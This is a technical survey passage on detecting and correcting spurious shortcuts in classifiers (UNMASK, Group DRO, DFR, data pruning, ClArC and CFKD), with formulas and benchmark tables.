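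### Letting a language model propose patterns

A short program can often check whether a text contains a pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses such programs to automate the search for features a model wrongly relies on. Its main test was on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had found shortcuts in this task, such as treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, so the test could show whether the search recovered them.

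The method has six steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 examples in small batches, without their labels. It proposes surface patterns and writes an expression for each that is either true or false for any example.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the expressions, and the program merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
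4. The program looks at examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier still predicts that label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. The expression confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the answer.
6. A pattern counts as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

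On MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Checking and merging reduced these to 172, and the statistical stage selected ten of them. The researchers then tested two older language models and found that BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. A run cost about $10 in language model fees.

| Pattern | Associated answer | Odds ratio | Drop for BERT (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
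| The sentences share more than two words | Implies | 3.49 | 15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There" or "is" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 7.4 | Neither |

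An odds ratio of 2.86 means that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the pattern is present. A correlation in the data isn't enough to show that a model relies on the pattern. In the table, BERT relied on three patterns that RoBERTa did not, although both were trained on the same examples, and the pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models.

That last result is less certain than it looks because the researchers had only 27 usable edits. The average drop was 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 points for negation, and they estimated that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. They believe the models don't use the pattern, but a larger sample might show otherwise.

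Ravuru and Srivastava also tested UNMASK on CivilComments, a set of about 269,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. Six of the ten patterns it selected contained words for race, religion or sexual orientation. Together they covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, missing only men and women. Removing words for sexual orientation lowered BERT's estimated probability of toxicity by 49 percentage points. A simpler search for single words that predict toxicity found only insults.

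These effects are upper limits, because an edit usually removed all the selected patterns in a comment at once. When the researchers removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still had a significant effect on BERT. They used those nine to define groups and retrained BERT's last layer on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that earlier work reached with human group labels.

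One of the ten patterns was the use of words such as "idiot", and removing it had the largest effect, at 67 points. Most people would say an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, so the method had found a feature that BERT depends on, but not necessarily a spurious one.

The researchers ran a control experiment on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" are a legitimate sign of a bad review. UNMASK found that these words predicted the label, but removing them changed BERT's answers by less than one point on average. It therefore reported no shortcuts, which the researchers take as evidence that the test works. However, the edits had to preserve each review's opinion, so BERT could probably still infer that opinion from other words. The control shows that BERT doesn't depend on particular words in these reviews, but not that UNMASK can tell core features from spurious ones.

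A human reviewer checked 100 of the edits and found that 94 left the right answer unchanged and 98 removed the pattern. The reviewer checked only five edits per pattern, which is too few to rule out problems with any single pattern.

### What the data cannot reveal

Each method can find only certain kinds of features. G-AUDIT needs a recorded attribute, SpRAy needs enough similar heatmaps to form a cluster, and UNMASK needs a pattern that fits in a short expression, which excludes most differences in topic or style. An empty result is therefore hard to interpret. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first three steps of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers ranked by preference, they got 95 candidates from one of its six parts but no significant patterns. They could not tell whether that part had no surface patterns or only ones that the method can't express.

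When two features always appear together, no search method can tell from the images and labels alone which one is spurious. In the images from Shah and colleagues, zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. If one person labeled them by digit and another by vehicle, they would produce identical datasets. A method given only the images and labels would return the same answer for both, so it would be wrong about which feature is spurious in at least one case. Someone has to supply the missing information by explaining the task or by collecting examples in which the two features disagree. Drenkow and colleagues likewise leave it to experts to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is a flaw in the data or a legitimate medical sign.

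### What a better detector would have to show

A better detector must find shortcuts that its users don't already know about. To test this, one group of researchers could plant shortcuts in a dataset and another could search for them, with all settings fixed in advance. The planted shortcuts should include some that nobody recorded, some that cover the whole image, and some with only a few exceptions, because current methods perform poorly on these.

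A better detection method would also have to avoid false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for checking the internal features of medical image models, compared 12 detection methods on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut where none existed. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms, but only five detected a weak planted shortcut, so this rule would have missed it.

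When a detector reports a shortcut, it should show how much the model's answers change when that feature alone changes. It should list the features it couldn't test properly separately from those the model ignores, so that readers don't mistake a test with only 27 edits for evidence that the model ignores a feature. Its findings should also predict errors on new data. If it reports that a skin-cancer model relies on the type of camera, the model should make more mistakes on new photographs where the link between camera type and cancer is absent or reversed.

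## Rebalancing the training examples

Once a developer knows which feature a model wrongly relies on, the simplest remedy is to change how much each training example counts. Rebalancing methods give more influence to the few examples where that feature predicts the wrong label, or remove some of the other examples. Most of these methods need group labels for at least part of the data.

### Reweighting and resampling

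Suppose a developer trains on 800 of the thousand birds and keeps 200 for validation, the same split that Delzer and Bender used for most of their small datasets. The training set then has two groups of 392 images and two groups of 8. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by a weight that depends on the size of its group:

minimise (1/n) × Σ w × ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where w = n / (m × n_g)

Here n is the number of examples (800), m is the number of groups (4) and n_g is the size of example i's group. An image from a large group gets a weight of about 0.51 and one from a small group gets 25, a 49-fold difference. Each group then has the same total weight, so the weighted accuracy equals the average-group accuracy. The bird model clearly beats the background model on this measure.

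Resampling has much the same effect. It draws training images at random, with an equal chance for each group. In two passes, or 1,600 draws, each image from a small group comes up about 50 times and each image from a large group about once. A cruder version discards images until all groups are the same size, which would leave 32 of the 800 images.

### Group DRO

Weights based on size ignore how difficult each group is. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the largest one:

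minimise over θ the largest value of L_g(θ) + C / √n_g

L_g is the average loss in group g. The second term gives small groups extra priority, and the developer chooses the constant C. With C = 1, the second term is about 0.05 for a group of 392 examples and 0.35 for a group of 8. If both groups have an average loss of 0.20, their adjusted losses are 0.25 and 0.55, so training concentrates on the small group until its average loss is about 0.30 below the large group's.

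The extra priority is useful because small groups usually have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding the C term raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value of C was 2. With C = 4, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

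Always training on the worst group can make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a running weight for each group. Whenever they draw an example, they multiply its group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1. With η = 0.1 and a loss of 1, the weight grows by about 11% before rescaling. They then scale the model's update by the group's weight.

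They compared the method with ordinary training and resampling on three datasets, tuning the settings of each. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| | ERM | Resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Resampling did nearly as well on Waterbirds but was worse than ordinary training on the sentence pairs, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group. Choosing different fixed weights might not have solved this. Sagawa and colleagues show that some set of weights matches Group DRO when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl), but that there may be no such set for the more complicated losses of neural networks.

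### How a network can memorise eight birds

Changing the weights on the training examples may have no effect if the network is large enough to memorise the exceptions. Suppose a network uses the background to classify the 784 birds in their expected places and recognises the other 16 by accidental details, such as a particular branch. It classifies all 800 images correctly, so every loss is close to zero. Multiplying a loss by 25 still leaves it close to zero, and the largest of the four group losses is also close to zero. The C terms don't depend on the model, so training can't reduce them. This network therefore comes close to minimising all three objectives, even though it will mislabel a new image of a duck on land.

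In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments on CelebA with standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both fitted the worst group almost perfectly in training, and Group DRO did no better than ERM on that group in testing.

The remedy is strong regularisation, which prevents the network from fitting every training example. One form adds a penalty to the loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another form, early stopping, ends training after a few passes through the data, before the network has memorised the exceptions.

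| Worst-group test accuracy | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training (ERM) worse. A network that can't fit every example has to get some wrong, and errors in a small group hardly change the average loss. With the strong penalty, the ERM model correctly classified only 35.7% of the training examples in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The method therefore needs both regularisation, to prevent memorisation, and the worst-group objective, to keep errors from concentrating in the small groups.

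The right amount of regularisation differs between models. For the language model BERT, a stronger penalty did not help on the sentence pairs, but early stopping did. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods and found that the right amount is hard to choose when the validation set has only two images from each small group.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is cheaper, and it needs group labels for only a small part of the data. It has three steps:

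1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Build a balanced set B with the same number of examples from each group.
3. Freeze every layer except the last, and retrain the last layer on B.

The third step solves a much smaller problem than training the whole network:

minimise over W and b: (1/|B|) × Σ ℓ(W φ(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ)

φ(x) is the list of features that the frozen layers compute from an image, |B| is the number of examples in the balanced set, and W and b are the settings of the last layer. The method assumes that ordinary training has already produced features that describe the bird, and that the last layer merely gives the background too much weight.

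The smallest group limits the size of B, so the 800 training images allow a balanced set of only 32. Delzer and Bender explain that DFR works better with images the network was not trained on, but the 200 validation images would provide a balanced set of only eight. DFR's developers used a set a quarter the size of their training data. With 32 images and hundreds of features per image, even a single layer can memorise its examples.

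The assumption that a network has already learned useful features does not always hold. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) retrained either the whole network or only its last layer on images with randomly altered spurious features. For a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on a version of Waterbirds, retraining the last layer worked nearly as well as full retraining, with worst-group accuracy of 95.7% compared with 98.2%. For a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, the figures were 19.0% and 71.3%. The second network had apparently never learned to represent the animals well, so a new last layer had few useful features to draw on.

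### Removing a few hard examples

Data pruning deletes some training examples. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a small number of difficult examples can cause most of a network's reliance on a spurious feature. They drew a line through 100 images of one class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Those images made up 0.2% of the training set. They then drew the same line through every test image of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

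The outcome depended on which 100 images had the line. Before adding any lines, the researchers had ranked the images from easiest to hardest by a network's error on them early in training. The network mislabelled almost none of the test images when the line was in the 100 easiest images, but almost all of them when it was in the 100 hardest. In easy images, the network learned to use the line at first but later learned to ignore it because the object itself was enough to label the image, whereas in hard images the line remained the easiest way to reduce the error.

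This suggests deleting the hardest examples in each class when the spurious feature is unknown, because the harmful examples should be among them. Mulchandani and Kim tried this on a classifier that labeled celebrities as male or female. In the training images, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Deleting a small share of the hardest images clearly improved accuracy on women with glasses. To check the explanation, the researchers also deleted only men with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of them improved accuracy a lot, but removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, made no difference.

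The same rule can backfire when the spurious feature is strong. Among the thousand birds, the hardest images for a network are probably the 20 whose backgrounds don't match their labels. Deleting the hardest 2% could remove all of them and leave a dataset in which the background predicts the label perfectly. For data like this, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels and delete hard examples only from the groups that fit the shortcut.

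| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.8% | 98.1% | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 93.2% | 77.7% | 81.4% |
| DFR (using training data) | 90.2% | 97.0% | 71.5% | 82.5% |
| Pruning | 90.9% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 81.1% |

The paper calls these results state of the art, but the lead over DFR on Waterbirds is within the margin of error and comes with lower average accuracy. On MultiNLI, Group DRO did better. The paper also equalised the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, so pruning hard examples may not explain the whole gain.

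A developer who doesn't know what the spurious feature is can't tell whether it is weak or strong, and so can't tell whether deleting the hardest examples will help. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, compared ways of choosing which examples to keep when training on only 10% of each dataset. On Waterbirds, keeping the hardest images gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%, and keeping the easiest gave 39.9%. On a dataset of cars, keeping the hardest gave 28.5%, compared with 51.1% for a random selection. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, also warn that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

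Fazla and Hashemi attribute such failures to the use of a single difficulty score, which mostly reflects whether the background fits the label and says little about how hard the bird is to recognise. They train two networks to separate the two:

1. The first network learns the shortcut. After each pass through the data, the images with the lowest loss get more weight, which strengthens whatever the network finds easiest.
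2. The second network trains with the first one's log-probabilities added to its output. It gains little by learning the shortcut again, so it has to learn something else.
3. Each image gets two scores: its average loss in the first network and its average loss in the second.

The method first keeps images that were hard for the first network, which are mostly the exceptions, and then fills the remaining places with images that cover a range of difficulty for the second network. Ordinary training on the selected 10% reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on the cars, without any group labels. A random selection with equal groups, which requires labels, reached 92.7% and 84.0%. Most of the benefit on these two datasets therefore probably comes from balancing the groups, and the difficulty scores mainly make that possible without labels.

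Deleting examples works only if it happens before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that training a finished network for 70 more passes without the examples that contained the spurious pattern left its reliance on that pattern about the same.

### Several shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one known spurious feature, but most real data have several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) showed that with nearly every method they tested, reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature increased its reliance on another.

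UrbanCars is a controlled test in which a model must tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image also has a background and a second object, for example an alley and a fire hydrant, or a forest road and a cow. In the training data, the background matches the type of car in 95% of the images, and so does the object. Both match in 90.25% of the images, and neither does in 0.25%.

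Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls in each kind of image. Subtracting these drops from the overall accuracy gives the following figures.

| Method | Group labels for | Overall | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
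| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| DFR | background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| DFR | both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

When Group DRO had labels only for the background, accuracy on cars with an unusual background rose by about 10 points, but accuracy on cars with an unusual object fell by 17 points. Balancing the backgrounds makes them useless for predicting the label, but the object still matches the label 95% of the time. Methods that infer the groups from a network's early mistakes had a similar problem, because the network learned the background first and the object later.

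Having labels for both features helped, but balancing every combination of them can leave very little data. The two rarest groups in UrbanCars each make up 0.125% of the images, so cutting all eight groups to that size keeps only 1% of the training set. This method had an overall accuracy of 71.1%.

Li and colleagues also found that many pictures of cartons in ImageNet have a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to all the test images lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training on images with altered textures or backgrounds seemed to increase reliance on the watermark, since adding one then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this is a difference of three pictures, and the evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

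Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, requires the developer to know the types of shortcut but not which images contain them. For each type, the developer prepares training images with that feature altered, for example by swapping backgrounds, and trains a separate last layer on them. A further classifier estimates which kind of alteration d a new image x most resembles, and its estimates determine how much each layer contributes:

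output = Σ P(d | x) × (output of layer d)

On UrbanCars, this gave 96.7% accuracy overall and 90.8% when both features were unusual. On ImageNet, it reduced the drop caused by the watermark from 25.4 points to 6.2 with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The method doesn't protect against shortcuts nobody has thought of. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual tests wouldn't reveal them either, since they check only for known ones.

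### Why removing one shortcut can hurt

Li and colleagues had left the theory to others. Alavi supplies one for a simple linear model, in which each feature has a strength and pushes the answer towards one label. In one version of the model, the strength is the logarithm of the odds that the feature matches the label, so a feature that matches 95% of the time has a strength of 2.9. The model is right when this total is positive:

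core feature + shortcuts that agree with the label − shortcuts that contradict it

Suppose the core feature has a strength of 3, the background 4 and the object 2.

| | Nothing removed | Object removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the label | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Only the object contradicts it | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Only the background contradicts it | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Both contradict it | −3 | −1 | 1 |

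Removing the object makes the model fail on images where only the background is misleading, which it got right before because the object helped to outweigh the background. The background's strength hasn't changed, so a wider gap doesn't prove, as Li and colleagues assumed it did, that the model now relies on the background more. The worst total still improves, from −3 to −1. This fits their results, since accuracy on images where both features were unusual rose in every row of the UrbanCars table with labels for one feature.

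The example also shows that a developer may not have to remove every shortcut. Once the background is gone, the core feature outweighs the object and every total is positive. Alavi proves that in this model the most efficient solution is to remove the strongest shortcuts first and stop when the core feature outweighs those that remain.

Tests on real networks mostly matched the theory. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature and retrained the network on images with altered backgrounds, altered watermarks or both. Altering only the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Altering both raised it to 98.2%. In a test with eight shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading. The theory did not predict one result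 from an experiment with four shortcuts, in which groups that should have been unaffected lost 8.5 points, mostly because the network recognised the animals poorly and had depended on the shortcuts.

That four-shortcut experiment also shows a basic limit of rebalancing, which can't give more weight to images that don't exist. With two classes and four shortcuts there are 32 groups. The training set had 8,000 images of cats and dogs, and each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. The chance that all four contradict the label is 0.05⁴, so the expected number of such images in the whole set is only 0.05. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% for Group DRO and 43.6% for DFR, compared with 70.9% for training on images in which all four shortcuts had been randomised. Language data can have even more groups. The nine patterns that BERT used on MNLI would define 1,536 groups across the dataset's three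 labels.

*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, 2025) reports that a trained network contains a smaller network that uses only core features, and that extracting it can reduce reliance on several shortcuts without group labels. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for Transformers, suggests as one possible explanation of its results that a model relies less on a strong shortcut when a weak one is also present, but leaves the study of how shortcuts interact to future work. If this hypothesis is right, a simple sum of shortcut strengths does not describe every model.

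Editing images can fill groups that rebalancing cannot, but only if the edits are good. On UrbanCars, Alavi's method reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% with exact edits, which were possible because the dataset's pictures are assembled from separate parts. Group DRO reached 80.5% and DFR 86.9%. This DFR result is far above that of Li and colleagues, so the details of applying a method can matter a great deal. When a generative model made the edits, the accuracy of Alavi's method fell to 72.0%. These edits rarely damaged the main object, but across the datasets Alavi checked, only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the type of background.

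## Correcting an image model with explanations and counterfactual examples

A group of only eight images gives rebalancing little data to use. Three other methods start from a trained model and use what it has learned to decide what to change. Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) removes the spurious feature from the model's internal representation of each image. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) trains the model to stop responding to that feature. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the model changes its answer, then adds to the training data the edited images that misled the model.

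### The direction of a spurious feature

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, which act as the coordinates of a point. Both ClArC methods assume that the spurious feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these points, so that adding water to a picture moves its point along that direction and removing the water moves it back.

To estimate this direction, the developer takes images from a single class, such as waterbirds, and compares those with and without the feature:

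v = (average activations with water) − (average activations without water)

The images must come from one class because most training images of water also show a waterbird. Comparing all images would mix differences in background with differences in bird type.

An older approach trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of images and uses its weights as the direction. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by adding artificial features to images and measuring how the activations changed. In one network, the difference between averages had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true change (1 is a perfect match), while the classifiers' directions stayed below 0.6. Classifiers can miss the true direction because the boundary that best separates two noisy clusters isn't necessarily perpendicular to the direction from one to the other.

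### P-ClArC: projecting the feature out

P-ClArC, which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced, inserts an extra layer that gives every image the same value along v. With v scaled to length 1, the layer replaces the activations a with:

a + (v · (z − a)) × v

Here z is the average for images without the feature. Suppose there are only two activations, one for the bird and one for the background. An image has the values (5, 7) and z is (5, 2). If v is (0, 1), the layer outputs (5, 2), so the background becomes average and the bird stays the same. If the developer wrongly estimates v as (0.6, 0.8), the layer outputs (2.6, 3.8), which removes only part of the background and almost half of the bird's value, even though this estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true direction.

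In one of the networks that Dreyer and colleagues trained on skin photographs, P-ClArC reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 84.2% to 19.7%. Its layer also affects every class, so when the team used it to stop a network from associating timestamps with a fish called the tench, accuracy fell on classes related to timestamps, such as digital clocks.

P-ClArC takes little compute. It needs no further training if the spurious feature appears in only one class. Otherwise the developer briefly fine-tunes the layers after the projection and freezes the earlier ones, so that the direction v stays valid. Delzer and Bender computed v in seconds and usually finished fine-tuning in one or two minutes. Deciding where to insert the projection layer took most of the work. They tried 13 positions, and the best one differed even between two versions of the same dataset.

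### RR-ClArC: penalising sensitivity

RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and changes the training objective:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (g · v)²

The gradient g describes how the model's output responds to small changes in the activations, so g · v is the rate at which the output changes along the spurious direction. If a step of 0.1 along v raises the output by 0.3, the rate is 3 and the penalty is 9λ. The penalty is zero when small changes to the background don't affect the output. As in P-ClArC, the layers up to the one where v was measured stay frozen.

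The developer can apply the penalty to one class only. A network can then learn to ignore timestamps when recognising a tench but still use similar features to recognise a digital clock.

In one test, Dreyer and colleagues added a nearly invisible pattern to skin photographs from one class. When they added it to every test image, a ResNet-18 network was 56.8% accurate without correction, 59.9% with P-ClArC and 71.2% with RR-ClArC. On ordinary images, RR-ClArC lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.5%.

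The penalty added about 20% to training time in their largest network. Delzer and Bender measured an increase of 10% to 100% per pass through the data, depending on the layer, and sometimes needed more than 200 passes. They also had to search values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million. Small changes in the settings could greatly affect the result, and good settings for one dataset could fail on another.

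### CFKD: using misleading edits as training images

CFKD came from a project to count follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in tissue from rats' ovaries. Toxicity tests require separate counts of primordial and growing follicles. The two types differ in their layers of granulosa cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. In *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) first examined heatmaps of a model's decisions. These suggested that the model was not using the cell layers but didn't show what it used instead. Edited images showed that it used size, because the editing software changed the model's answer from "primordial" to "growing" by enlarging the follicle without adding cells.

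The current version of CFKD has five steps:

1. Train an image generator on the training images.
2. Use the generator to edit each image until the model changes its answer.
3. Show the original and the edit to a teacher, who decides whether the right answer has changed too.
4. If it hasn't, add the edit to the training data with the original label. If it has, discard the edit.
5. Retrain the model on the enlarged dataset, and repeat the process if necessary.

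Suppose a model relies on the background and the generator edits a landbird on land. Adding water is enough to make the model predict "waterbird". The teacher still labels the image a landbird, so CFKD adds a landbird on water, one of the rare groups, to the training set. If the generator changes both the bird and the background, it produces a waterbird on water. The dataset already has plenty of those, so CFKD discards the edit.

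To choose between versions of the model, CFKD uses "feedback accuracy", the share of edits to validation images for which the teacher agrees that the right answer has changed. In the 2023 experiments, feedback accuracy rose and fell with accuracy on unbiased test images, while ordinary validation accuracy did not. But feedback accuracy depends entirely on the teacher, and a teacher who relied on the same shortcut as the model would accept edits that changed only the background.

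CFKD needed more resources than any other method Delzer and Bender tested. They made four edits of each of 1,000 images, so the teacher had 4,000 edits to judge. At ten seconds each, this would take a person about 11 hours. They used a model trained on balanced data as the teacher instead of a person, and ran only one round.

### A comparison on small, heavily skewed datasets

In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender compared these three methods with Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, and DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data. They used five datasets, two of them medical.

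| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the celebrity smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Blond | Does the celebrity have blond hair? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Is the follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

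They built two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 1,000 images per version. The symmetric version has groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490, like the thousand birds. The asymmetric version has groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10, so the spurious feature is evenly split in one class and rare in the other. In both versions, the smallest group has eight training images and two validation images. They left Follicles in its natural proportions, with 1,507 images and 93 training images in the smallest group.

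For each version, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and applied every method to the same network. The first set of results uses true group labels for all the methods that need them. CFKD doesn't use group labels.

| Average-group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
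| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
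| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | **84.1** | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | **88.3** | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | **81.0** | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
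| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | **51.2** | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | **84.4** | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | **55.8** | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | **67.9** | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | **68.7** | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | **75.6** | 60.5 |
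| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | **70.8** |
| Mean | 22.3 | **63.4** | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD had the highest average-group accuracy on six of the nine versions and came second on two others. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was much smaller, averaging about three points over RR-ClArC. P-ClArC and Group DRO gained less, but they were the only methods that raised average-group accuracy on every version.

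CFKD was probably consistent mainly because it creates new images for the small groups, while the other methods have to learn from the same eight images. This made the clearest difference on the Blond datasets, where CFKD raised average-group accuracy by 6.4 and 11.0 points and no other method gained more than 2.4. Eight blond men can't represent the variety of men's faces. CFKD also relied mostly on default settings and feedback accuracy, which avoided the need to select among many versions by their results on two validation images.

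In most cases, DFR's balanced set consisted of 32 training images that the network already classified perfectly, so the loss was close to zero from the start and DFR had almost nothing to learn from. On Follicles, the balanced set had 372 images, the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR raised average-group accuracy by about ten points. DFR normally uses images held back from the original training, and Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, so the comparison shows how well they repair a network with very little data, not how well they can work in general.

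CFKD failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Average-group accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while the two rebalancing methods and P-ClArC all helped. The researchers found nothing obviously wrong with the edited images, but without expertise in pathology they couldn't tell whether the edits were realistic or whether the teacher had labelled them correctly. On the symmetric version, CFKD also had lower worst-group accuracy than both ClArC methods. Camelyon17 is the closest of the constructed datasets to a real medical problem, so CFKD's high average across all datasets is a poor reason to choose it for medical problems.

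There are two reasons to be cautious about CFKD's overall lead. Its teacher had learned from balanced data, which gave CFKD information about unusual images that the other methods didn't have. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors, so the study isn't an independent test of the method. An earlier paper by Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, reports the same CFKD figures for the symmetric datasets and Follicles, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations. Their results for DFR differ, however. On Follicles, DFR scored 73.3% in the earlier paper and 82.7% in the later one, which reduced CFKD's lead from 10.6 points to 1.2.

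### CFKD needs a good editor and a good teacher

The 2025 paper also tested CFKD with four image editors on the symmetric datasets.

| Average-group accuracy (%) | Camelyon17 | Smiling | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.3 | 51.4 | 51.1 |
| ACE | 55.3 | 79.4 | 51.1 |
| DiME | 48.4 | 62.1 | 51.1 |
| FastDiME | 50.8 | 60.6 | 88.1 |
| SCE | 78.7 | 79.6 | 94.5 |

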